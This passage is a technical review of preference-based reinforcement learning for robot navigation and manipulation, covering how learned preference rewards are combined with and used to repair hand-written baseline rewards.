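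People who never make mistakes give less information about how much better one outcome is than another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always picks the better outcome gives the same ranking in both cases: win, safe action, loss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the win. But with β = 1, a person would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9. No robot project collects enough answers to tell these rates apart, so in practice the learned size of a large difference depends mostly on how the network happens to generalise.

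### The first results

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop and a four-legged one walk. Each task had a hand-written reward. The researchers hid it from the robot and used it only to score the result or to run a *scripted teacher*, a program that uses a known reward to answer queries. With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on the hidden reward. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success.

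Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged robot, where human answers were clearly more useful, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. But each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

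The researchers had more mixed results on seven Atari video games, for which they collected 5,500 human answers per game. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the program did better than one trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

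These experiments provide limited evidence about learning unspoken preferences, because the contractors followed written rules. For the hopping robot, for example, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. The results show that a network can recover a known goal from comparisons. Learning unwritten preferences, such as those about politeness in a corridor, requires this ability but is harder. The researchers also removed a penalty on large motor forces from the robot tasks, since people cannot see forces in a video and a reward learned from their comparisons can hardly include what the clips do not show.

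The hopping robot's backflip is closer to the intended use because it had no ready-made reward. The researchers gave 900 answers themselves in less than an hour, and the robot then did one backflip after another, landing upright each time. The evidence for this is a video.

### Using each answer better

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the next major system, addressed two kinds of waste in this procedure. An untrained robot twitches or falls over, so a person can teach it very little by comparing clips of its motion. The 2017 system's learning algorithms also discarded old experience after each update, so the robot needed a great deal of new experience.

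Before the first query, their robot explores on its own for 10,000 steps. During this phase it receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r = log(distance to the k-th nearest state seen so far)

A state far from those the robot has already visited earns a high reward, so the robot learns to move in many different ways. In the corridor it might drive to both walls, approach people and back away, so the first clips would show real differences in behaviour.

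PEBBLE also stores all the robot's past experience and trains on it repeatedly. This is efficient, but the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward network. For example, the network may have given +0.2 when the robot drove between the talkers at step 30,000, but would give −0.5 after a few hundred more answers. Training on the old reward would encourage the robot to repeat the move, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward network changes. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration before the first query improved it further.

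With 1,400 scripted answers, PEBBLE matched an algorithm that trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, but those tasks used between 2,500 and 50,000 scripted answers. At four seconds an answer, 25,000 answers would take a person about 28 hours.

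The researchers acted as teachers in some smaller tests. They taught the hopping robot a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the earlier work, although neither team measured the quality of the flips. A two-legged robot trained on a hand-written reward had learned to get the maximum score while walking on only one leg. A robot trained on a reward learned from 200 human answers walked on both legs. This is a small but direct example of people's comparisons avoiding an error in a hand-written reward.

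### Teachers who make mistakes

Most of PEBBLE's results come from a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to find out what happens with less perfect teachers. They wrote six:

- one that never errs
- one that chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model
- one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time
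- one that skips pairs in which neither segment is any good
- one that declares a tie when the segments are close
- one that gives more weight to the end of a clip

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method were tested with each teacher on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE did better in most settings. Both methods coped well with skipped pairs and ties, which on the four-legged robot even led to better results than a perfect answer to every query. But both often did badly with the two teachers that could give wrong answers. Training the network towards slightly less confident predictions, a standard remedy, made little difference.

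An interface for people should therefore probably offer "tie" and "can't tell" buttons, since a forced guess can do more harm than a missing answer. It is less clear whether a 10% error rate is realistic. If each pair had one right answer and mistakes were independent, the 67% to 69% self-agreement that de Heuvel and colleagues found would imply an error rate of about 20%. (The change of viewing format may also have changed what people preferred, in which case some of these were not mistakes.)

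Later methods try to find and correct the wrong answers. *RIME* (2024), for example, keeps answers that are close to the network's predictions and reverses some that are not. Its performance still fell noticeably when 30% of answers were wrong, though more answers helped. This approach may also reverse a correct answer when the person noticed something the network has not learned yet.

In all these tests, the mistakes are more or less random or depend only on the rewards. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such error models as too simple and proposes more complex ones. If people consistently misjudge distances behind the robot, for example, more answers of the same kind will not correct the reward.

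### Which step earned the answer?

A person judges a whole clip, but the policy usually learns from the reward of each step. Suppose the robot drives between people who are talking in a clip of fifteen steps, and the network gives the clip a total reward of −3. It could assign −3 to the step that crosses the gap and 0 to the others, or −0.2 to every step. It could even assign the whole −3 to the approach, when the robot was still driving normally. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the sum, so all of these splits fit the person's answer equally well. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

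Other clips help narrow down which part of the motion people dislike. If people don't mind clips that show only the approach, the network has to assign the low reward to the crossing. With enough varied clips, the network would learn the right division of reward between the two, but a few hundred answers leave a lot of room for error, and the policy then trains on whatever division the network has learned.

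Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid asking the network about single steps. Their method starts from a fixed set of recorded segments and some comparisons between them. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a network that estimates *advantage*, which is how an action compares with the best one available, instead of reward. It adds up the estimates over a segment τ to get a total, A(τ), and then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every step in the segment the same weight:

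w(τ) = exp(A(τ) / λ)

With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2.0 counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as one with a total of 1.0. A smaller λ concentrates training on the segments with the highest totals. In the robot-arm experiments, the program set λ so that the policy learned from the equivalent of about a tenth of the data.

The clearest test compares this method with a version that uses the same advantage network but weights each step separately. The table shows average success over ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Where there are two figures, the first is for a simple network and the second is for a Transformer.

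| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS, weighting whole segments | 51%, 52% | 78%, 78% |
| Same networks, weighting single steps | 40%, 44% | 67%, 63% |
| Best competing method | 50% | 73.5% |
| Imitating all the recorded actions equally | 46% | 57% |

Weighting whole segments gains 8 to 15 percentage points over weighting single steps. The lead over the best competing method is smaller, at about 5 points with 500 comparisons and 1 or 2 with 50. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the network on 64-step segments but updated the policy with shorter ones. Success fell from 78% with 64-step segments to 70% with 16 steps and 64% with 8, which supports their explanation that the network is unreliable on segments shorter than those it was trained on.

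Most of the comparisons came from a scripted teacher, and all the robots were simulated. Ten people who were not authors also gave 50 answers each on two tasks. PAWS succeeded in up to 86% of attempts at opening a door, compared with 77% for the best competing method. The difference at pressing a button was too small to mean much.

PAWS also depends on how the recordings were made. They came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout, and it made sense to weight all its steps equally. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suited to segments of mixed quality. These would be common in the corridor, where a robot can drive well for forty steps and then cut between two people, and PAWS would give all those steps equal weight. It also doesn't produce a reliable reward for each step, which a designer would need to add people's preferences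 to a baseline reward step by step.

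## Why keep a baseline reward, and how is it traded against preferences?

Marta and colleagues first train the robot on its hand-written baseline reward, so that people don't have to use their answers to teach it that parcels belong at the door.

### The argument for a baseline

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most robot tasks have a part that is easy to state.
2. A policy trained on that part already behaves sensibly.
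3. People who compare runs of that policy are choosing between sensible runs, so their answers are about what the hand-written reward leaves out.
4. The robot therefore needs fewer answers to learn what people want.

The claim that most tasks have a part that is easy to specify holds up well for navigation, where designers routinely reward arriving and penalise collisions. It fails for the hopping robot's backflip, which had no ready-made reward. Designers can also get the easy part wrong, as with the driving rewards that favoured crashing over staying parked.

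A robot trained on the baseline reward does not always behave sensibly. The robots that Soualhi and colleagues trained on a plain reward still often collided with people. If people were asked to compare pairs of runs from such a robot, many pairs would show one run with a collision and one without, and the answers would only repeat what the baseline already covers.

Even so, a robot that heads for the door gives people more to judge than one that moves at random. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, give this as a reason to start from an existing reward, since it leads the robot towards its goal early in training and makes the clips easier to evaluate. (A scripted teacher answered the queries in their main experiments, so those results cannot show how easy people find the clips.)

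Some mathematics supports the claim that each answer is more informative. If the robot delivers the parcel in one run and spins on the spot in the other, nearly everyone will choose the delivery. An answer that the program could have predicted with 99% confidence carries about 0.08 bits of information, while one it could only guess carries up to 1 bit. The latter carries less if the person is also guessing, as can happen when two sensible runs look almost the same.

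The argument fails when the baseline policy rarely or never shows the behaviour people want. Suppose the trained robot drives between the two talkers in 99 runs out of 100 and waits in the other. If the program pairs runs at random, only about 2% of the pairs will show one of each. A person who answers 100 queries can expect to see two such pairs and has about a 14% chance of seeing none. The other answers can teach the robot to drive between people more slowly, or closer to one side, but not to wait.

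Learning from comparisons alone also has this problem. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot only on comparisons in a small grid world, and it did not learn to avoid breaking vases. They suspect that the queries seldom included runs with few broken vases. In their own method, they reward the robot for keeping its actions varied, and they suggest a separate exploring policy for tasks where the important events are rare.

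If both runs in every pair deliver the parcel, people's answers don't show whether delivery matters. The preference reward learned from those answers may measure politeness well and still give a high score to a robot that never leaves its charging dock, since that robot disturbs nobody. The robot therefore has to train on both the baseline reward and the preference reward.

### How Marta and colleagues combine the two

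Marta and colleagues first train a policy to maximize the baseline reward. They then show people pairs of trajectories, ask which is better, and fit a reward estimator to the answers. This estimator supplies the preference reward. Finally, they use the estimator to train policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation Incorporating Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) ran a user study to collect preferences from real people, and used the answers to train a policy for a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. They describe the result as a system that can shift between people's navigation preferences and the baseline objectives. A social force model guides the robot, so it moves as if its goal were pulling it and the pedestrians were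 pushing it away.

This shows that the method can work with real people's answers, which an experiment with a scripted teacher cannot show. It is weaker evidence that a baseline reduces the number of answers needed, because we can't tell from a well-behaved policy how many answers the same people would have had to give without one.

Marta's thesis argues for keeping the objectives separate because a single reward value cannot capture most human goals. Many multi-objective methods still combine the objectives into one weighted sum to train the robot. But separate scores let the designer choose the weights later, after seeing what each choice leads to. For example, scores of 10 on the baseline and 2 on preference show that the robot was fast rather than considerate, which the designer could not tell from a total of 12.

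### What a weighted sum can and cannot find

Suppose training could produce three policies for the corridor. Policy A drives between the talkers, B waits for an opening behind one of them, and C waits until the corridor is empty. Each has a score on the baseline and a score on people's preferences. With a preference weight w, the weighted sum is

S = (1 − w) × baseline score + w × preference score

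| Policy | Baseline | Preference | S at w = 0.2 | S at w = 0.5 | S at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **8.4** | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | **8.4** |

All three policies are Pareto optimal. A has the highest weighted sum at a weight of 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.8. B stays highest at any weight between 0.375 and 0.625, so a designer who wants B does not have to set the weight very precisely.

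Now suppose B scores only 5 on each objective. It is still Pareto optimal, because A does worse on preference and C does worse on the baseline. But B's weighted sum is 5 at every weight, while the better of A and C always has at least 6, so no weight will select B. A designer who slowly raises the weight will see the robot switch from interrupting everyone to waiting for an empty corridor, and may wrongly conclude that no behavior in between exists.

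Peschl and colleagues use "Pareto frontier" for the set of all Pareto-optimal policies and "convex coverage set" for the part of it that weighted sums can reach. One defence of weighted sums is that the robot could toss a coin before each delivery to choose between A and C. It would then average 6 on both objectives, which beats B's 5 and 5. But people may still prefer B, which is mediocre every time, because a robot that tosses a coin would interrupt half the conversations in the corridor and deliver half the parcels very late.

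Other rules can select B. For example, the designer could require a preference score of at least 4 and choose the policy with the highest baseline score among those that meet it. This rule selects B because A fails the requirement and C has a lower baseline score. However, the designer has to decide what minimum preference score to require.

Another alternative to weights is a strict order of priority, which Chen and colleagues use in the program that makes their comparisons. A segment without a collision always beats one with a collision. If both or neither have a collision, the segment with more progress towards the goal wins. Time spent dangerously close to pedestrians changes the strength of the preference but never the winner. In the corridor, a segment in which the robot drives between the talkers would beat one in which it waits, because waiting makes less progress.

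The order is also no longer strict once the program learns a reward from it. The program records a preference of 0.9 to 0.1 when only one segment has a collision, and about 0.7 to 0.3 when the segments differ only in progress. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these preferences correspond to reward gaps of about 2.2 and 0.85. Both gaps are finite, so enough progress can in principle outweigh a collision, much as it can with hand-picked weights.

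### How rescaling changes the weight

Suppose the designer sets w to 0.2 and the weighted sum selects A. If the learned reward is then multiplied by 4, the preference scores of A, B and C become 8, 28 and 40. At the same setting, the sums are 9.6 for A, 11.2 for B and 9.6 for C, so B wins. In general, multiplying the preference reward by k has the same effect as changing the weight from w to

w′ = kw / (1 − w + kw)

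With w still set to 0.2, a factor of 4 gives an effective weight of 0.5, and a factor of 16 gives 0.8, which selects C.

This can happen by accident, since more consistent answers make the learned reward larger. Its scale can also drift during a training run as new answers arrive. Peschl and colleagues note that it is difficult to combine a fixed hand-written reward with a learned one that keeps changing.

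The usual precaution is to set the scale of each reward. Cao and colleagues shift and rescale the hand-written reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Peschl and colleagues divide each reward learned from demonstrations by the average return of the policy that imitates those demonstrations. de Heuvel and colleagues give each adjustable objective a range from −10 to 0.

These steps make a weight more repeatable, but equal weights still don't mean equal importance.

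### Learning the weights from people's answers

Peschl and colleagues combine a hand-written reward for the main task with one or more rewards learned from demonstrations, and they learn the weights from preferences instead of choosing them by hand. They assign a probability to every possible set of weights. They then ask which of two trajectories is better, raise the probability of the weights that agree with the answer, and train the policy on the average weights before asking again.

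A simplified version with the original policies A, B and C shows how this works. Suppose the preference weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the program starts by giving each value the same probability. A person then prefers B to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that answer is 0.20 if the weight is 0.2, 0.73 if it is 0.5, and 0.97 if it is 0.8. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the weights new probabilities of about 0.10, 0.39 and 0.51. If the person also prefers B to C, these probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The average weight is now 0.5, which selects B.

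The researchers tested the method in two small grid worlds, with a scripted teacher comparing runs. In one, a simulated robot had 75 steps to help six lost people and operate a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward covered only the extinguisher. The method learned a reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations, then learned the weights from the teacher's comparisons. The teacher always preferred the run that saved more people and used time at the extinguisher as a tiebreaker. The researchers compared the result with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which learned everything from comparisons.

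| Method | Answers | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peschl and colleagues | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

Ten answers were enough for the robot to save people consistently, though it spent less time at the extinguisher. This is the clearest support here that prior knowledge of the objectives reduces the number of answers needed. But the comparison is uneven, because one method had a hand-written reward and 50 demonstrations and only had to learn how to weigh two known objectives. The benefit might be much smaller if the demonstrations were hard to collect.

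The other grid world had parcels to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. The researchers varied how much weight the scripted teacher gave to delivering, helping and cleaning. With 25 answers each, most of the resulting policies closely matched the desired balance. However, the robots broke more vases when the hand-written delivery reward had a higher weight, because that reward didn't include vases. In the corridor, too, giving the baseline more weight would make the robot worse at respecting any preferences the baseline leaves out.

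In another test, the researchers dropped the delivery reward and had the scripted teacher prefer runs with *more* broken vases. The robot still learned to break fewer, because both sets of demonstrations avoided vases and no combination of the two learned rewards favoured breaking them. This protects against malicious answers when all the underlying rewards are safe. It also means people cannot ask for anything those rewards omit. If every reward scores a conversation the same as two strangers standing near each other, no choice of weights will make the robot treat them differently.

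The method is also sensitive to mistakes. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the policies matched the desired balance much less closely.

### One policy for many weights

The right weights may differ from person to person. Rather than train a new policy for each person, researchers can give the policy the weights as an input, alongside the robot's observations. They vary the weights during training and calculate the reward using the current values. Afterwards, the robot's behaviour can be adjusted by changing the weights, without retraining. *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020) introduced a navigation method of this kind, which needs only a small amount of preference data to choose the settings and led to higher user satisfaction.

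de Heuvel and colleagues built such a policy for a robot that has to get past a person. The baseline reward for approaching the goal and avoiding collisions always has a weight of 1. The adjustable weights cover keeping away from the person, arriving quickly, and imitating a demonstrated path that approaches the person and then circles around them.

They tested 33 settings with 100 simulated runs each, and the robot reached its goal without a collision in every run. With all the adjustable weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, while a policy trained on the baseline reward alone came within 0.64 metres. Two simpler algorithms that also took the weights as an input reached the goal in only 45% and 55% of runs.

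The policy also worked on two real robots without collisions, though a tracking system supplied the person's position. The robots had trained only with a person standing still. When the person walked towards them, they still avoided a collision but followed the demonstrated path less closely. The experiments provide little evidence about people's actual preferences, because a program generated the demonstrations and the researchers chose the weights.

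In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues also studied how to find the right weights for a person. Their simulated robot searched houses for objects, with adjustable weights for saving time, taking a short path, exploring rooms, seeing many objects and staying safe. They tested it in 100 runs in houses it had not seen. With equal weights, it found the object 60% of the time. It succeeded 50% of the time when safety had four times the weight of each other objective, and 68% of the time when exploring rooms had that weight instead.

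The researchers left success out of the adjustable objectives because everyone wants the robot to find the object. The success rate still changed with the weights, although some of the difference may be due to chance because the sample was only 100 runs. Designers who let people adjust a robot's style should therefore check how well it performs the baseline task at every setting.

To test how well comparisons reveal the weights, the researchers had experts choose weights for five situations, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps. They measured how well the weights inferred from comparisons matched the experts' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. After 50 ordinary comparisons, the similarity was 0.36, which is worse than using equal weights, since that always scores at least 0.45 with five objectives. It took 500 comparisons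 to reach 0.90.

Comparing groups of runs worked much better. The program showed two runs made with one set of weights next to two runs made with another, to make the difference in style easier to see. With 25 of these comparisons, the match reached 0.94. Five people then judged whether the resulting behaviour suited the situations. Runs based on group comparisons won 65% of the time and those based on ordinary comparisons won 55%, compared with 50% by chance. This is a modest success, and the panel was very small.

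Hwang and colleagues assume that a person's weights stay constant, but the right balance in a corridor can change between deliveries. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores people's spoken feedback as rules that depend on the surroundings. The system uses these rules to set the weights of an already trained navigation policy while the robot moves. The researchers tested it in a user study and on real robots indoors, and report that it reliably captured what users wanted.

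### Moving gradually from the baseline to preferences

The weight can also change during training. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, start with a policy that already does well on the environment's own reward, and then shift it towards a preference reward:

R = (1 − α) × environment reward + α × preference reward

At the start of this stage α is 0, and it rises steadily to 1. The gradual change is meant to prevent "unlearning", in which a policy loses skills because its reward suddenly changes.

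The researchers also adjust the preference reward by subtracting the score the original policy's actions would have received in the same situations. Behaviour the robot had already learned then receives roughly zero reward, and new behaviour that people prefer receives more.

They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots and on Atari games. For the robots, programs trained on altered rewards stood in for people, and each supplied only ten recorded runs. One program, whose reward gave moving forward ten times the usual weight, scored 105 on the environment's original reward. A robot that switched straight to the learned reward, without the subtraction, scored roughly zero. With the full method, the robot scored within one point of the program.

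The full method came closest to the desired behaviour in 10 of 12 robot tasks. A version with the subtraction but no gradual change ranked between third and eighth out of nine. Across robot tasks and games, the method beat the other approaches on 17 of 21 tasks. These results support the gradual schedule, but the robot experiments tested whether one program could learn to behave like another.

The schedule also ends with no weight on the baseline. That can work in these experiments because the preference reward comes from comparing the robot's behaviour with recordings of the desired behaviour, which include the basic task. In the corridor, people would compare runs that all deliver the parcel, so the preference reward might not reward delivery. A robot trained this way could become more polite but eventually stop delivering. The designer could stop α at 0.5 instead, but would then be choosing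 a fixed weight again.

### Does anyone need to set a weight?

Cao and colleagues object to treating the baseline as a separate, competing objective, because someone then has to tune the weights by hand. They prefer to add a learned correction to the baseline, so that people's comparisons determine how much the total reward differs from the baseline.

The objection is strong when the designer has to train a new policy for every combination of weights. With three objectives and ten possible values for each weight, there are up to a thousand combinations to try. The objection is weaker against methods that learn the weights from answers or train one policy for many combinations.

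A learned correction doesn't remove the trade-off either. Cao and colleagues rescale the baseline and limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. People's answers determine the balance within those limits, but the limits affect how strongly people can overrule the baseline.

Marta and colleagues chose a multi-objective approach to control how the robot balances its objectives. An explicit weight is useful when the balance has to change, as it does when the hospital robot has an emergency drug, because people can adjust the weight without comparing new clips.

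People only have that control if they can tell what a setting will do, and a preference weight of 0.5 means little to someone who works in the corridor. It would be better to show them recordings of the robot at several settings and let them choose. The recordings should include the baseline results, so that someone who chooses the most considerate robot can see how late the parcels will be.

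## Can preferences repair a baseline reward that is wrong?

Letting people choose among several settings helps only if one of them is good. A weight strengthens or weakens the whole baseline. If the corridor baseline is right about arriving but wrong about driving between two people who are talking, lowering the weight reduces the useful part along with the error. Another approach is to treat the baseline as a first guess at the true objective and use people's answers to learn where it is wrong.

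### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a hand-written reward is only evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. Her reward works well on test maps of dirt and grass, but later the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

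On Alice's maps, though, a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. A robot that knows which maps she used can infer that the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

To make this precise, the researchers assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. Let w̃ be the reward Alice wrote, w* the reward she really wants and M̃ her test map. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

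P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces on M̃)

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible w*, given what she wrote. Since M̃ contains no lava, the calculation can't separate a true reward that penalises lava by 10 from one that ignores it. If they were equally probable beforehand, they remain so. In the same way, a designer who tuned the corridor baseline in a simulator where nobody ever stopped to talk has provided no evidence about conversations.

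To choose a route, the program draws a sample of possible rewards, scores each step by its lowest reward in the sample, and picks the route with the best overall score. Maximising the average over all the possible rewards would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as using one average reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that reasoned about Alice's intentions drove into lava less often than those that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target.

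A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. The paper's example is a giant pot of gold. The corridor robot would stay out of conversations, but it might also refuse a new shortcut. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

They suggested asking the designer further questions, and He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a system that does so. It searches for the situation in which the designer's response would reduce its uncertainty most, shows it to the designer, and asks for a revised reward. In a simplified driving task, with both simulated designers and robotics experts, the system improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. But the designer still has to answer each question by writing a reward, which is harder than comparing two runs, and Booth and colleagues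 found that even experts do it poorly.

### A correction added to the baseline

Cao and colleagues use comparisons to adjust the written reward directly. In their *residual reward model*, the reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where r₀ is the baseline and r′ is the correction term, a neural network trained on people's answers. The baseline itself never changes. The program puts the whole sum r into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the network has to learn only what the baseline gets wrong. The network also receives the baseline's value as an input.

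This form follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that, before anyone has answered a query, the most probable true reward is the baseline, and that other rewards become less probable the further they are from it, following a bell curve with spread σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the answers is proportional to the probability of the answers given that reward, times the reward's probability beforehand. The logarithm of the bell curve is −(r − r₀)² / 2σ² plus a constant, and r − r₀ is just r′. Finding the most probable reward therefore means minimising

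preference loss + r′² / 2σ²

A small σ expresses trust in the baseline and makes corrections expensive.

In practice, the researchers replace the squared penalty with the limit of −1 to 1 on each step's correction. The penalty discourages all corrections but permits a large one if enough answers support it, whereas the limit doesn't penalize corrections within that range but rules out larger ones. If the baseline scores a bad step more than 2 points above a good one, no correction within the limit can reverse their order.

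The scale of the baseline therefore matters a lot, but the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers set it. The main text describes shifting and rescaling the baseline, while an appendix describes dividing it by its standard deviation only when that is above 1, which changed nothing in the reported experiments.

A designer could also train one network on demonstrations and then continue training it on comparisons, with no separate correction. When Cao and colleagues tried this on a button-pressing task, the robot's success rate levelled off at about 20%. The network almost stopped changing when they switched to comparisons. The robot's success rate reached 100% when they held the same demonstration reward fixed and added a correction.

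### What the correction achieved on robot tasks

The main experiments covered eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot arm pressed a button, swept a puck into a hole, opened a door, or unlocked a door. In two more, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learned to walk. The last two repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images instead of exact positions. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and each setting had ten training runs.

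The researchers tried baselines that were hand-written, written by a language model, or learned from demonstrations. With all three, the robots generally learned faster than with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons.

Robots trained on a baseline reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time in the two tasks where the researchers tested this with exact positions, and almost never when they had to use camera images. One hand-written baseline rewarded the arm only for moving its hand towards the object, but with a correction added, the robot still succeeded 100% of the time.

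To test the effect of wrong answers, the researchers flipped a share of the scripted teacher's answers at random, on the button task only. They compared their method with MRN, another system that learns from comparisons alone. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Wrong answers | Comparisons alone | With hand-written baseline | With language-model baseline | With demonstration baseline |
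|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

A fixed baseline probably helps because wrong answers can distort only the correction to it. But this protection weakens quickly as the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 15%. Some robots trained on a baseline alone reached 60%, so at 15% a robot might have done as well with no answers.

The researchers also tried a baseline with its sign reversed, so that the arm earned more for moving away from the button. The robot still learned to press the button every time. The network takes the baseline's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with the behaviour people prefer. By about 50,000 steps, the corrected reward matched nearly all of the teacher's preferences. But in the door-unlocking task, the reversed baseline made learning slower than with PEBBLE, which uses no baseline.

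Correcting a reversed baseline is a less demanding test than it looks, because the reversed baseline contains all the information in the original and the network only has to flip its sign. The corridor baseline has no term for conversations, so the network can't recover one by flipping the sign.

One test used real answers from five volunteers to train the arm to open a window. They gave 400 answers, in batches of 20, and the baseline rewarded only moving the hand towards the window. The robots learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, each clip was shown with its total score above it to help with close calls, and the instructions discouraged ties. The researchers report that, in comparisons of this kind, most people preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy, so the volunteers were not just following the score. Still, people judging a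 corridor robot would have no such score to look at.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical Franka Panda arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a cube and brought it to a target in 95% of attempts with the correction method and in none with PEBBLE. When the arm only had to push the cube, it succeeded in 95% of attempts with the correction method and 90% with PEBBLE, up from 70% and 50% at 600,000 steps, so on this easier task the baseline reward mainly saved training time. Each figure comes from five training runs with 20 attempts each. The results are good evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to a real arm, but they don't test the method on people's preferences, because a program produced all the preference labels from a known reward.

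### Comparing the robot with a reference policy

Most of these baselines were incomplete, but they pointed the robot towards its task. Preference-Based Reward Repair, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, is meant to repair baselines that lead to reward hacking. It also adds a learned correction g to a fixed baseline, but it changes which runs people compare and how the program fits the correction.

It needs a *reference policy*, an existing and possibly mediocre policy such as an old controller or an imitation of a few demonstrations. Each round goes like this:

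1. The program trains a policy on the baseline plus the current correction.
2. It records complete runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. A person compares runs of the one with runs of the other.
4. The program fits a new correction to all the answers so far.

Even if a robot that has found a loophole uses it in every run, one run by a mediocre robot that doesn't use it is enough to reveal the problem.

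The researchers give a simple case that shows how many comparisons this can save. Suppose the robot can choose among n routes and the baseline badly overrates one of them. If the program picks pairs of routes at random, a pair includes the overrated one with probability 2/n, so finding it takes n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 if there are 100 routes. The trained robot picks the overrated route straight away, so the first comparison with the reference policy exposes it.

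### Which of the two runs to correct

Suppose the corridor has a side passage, and the reference policy always uses it to go round the two people talking. The baseline reward is 8 for cutting through the conversation and 6 for going round, but a person prefers going round. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the baseline gives that preference a probability of σ(6 − 8) = 0.119.

Correcting the score for cutting through by −4 lowers it from 8 to 4, which raises the probability of the person's answer to σ(6 − 4) = 0.881. Correcting the score for going round by +4 raises it from 6 to 10, which gives the same probability, σ(10 − 8) = 0.881. Both corrections reduce the preference loss from 2.13 to 0.13, so the answer doesn't determine which one the program should choose.

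The choice matters when there is a third route. Suppose the robot could also wait a few seconds and pass behind one of the talkers. The baseline reward for this route is 7, and people would like it best, but nobody has seen it yet.

| Route | Baseline | −4 to cutting through | +4 to going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the conversation | **8** | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, then pass behind | 7 | **7** | 7 |
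| Go round by the side passage | 6 | 6 | **10** |

The robot's next policy waits and passes behind after the correction of −4, but copies the reference policy's detour after the correction of +4. In the second case, people may never see the robot wait.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their loss function to favour lowering the score of the rejected run. Let g(τ) be the sum of the corrections over a run τ, discounted in the same way as the reward. The loss is

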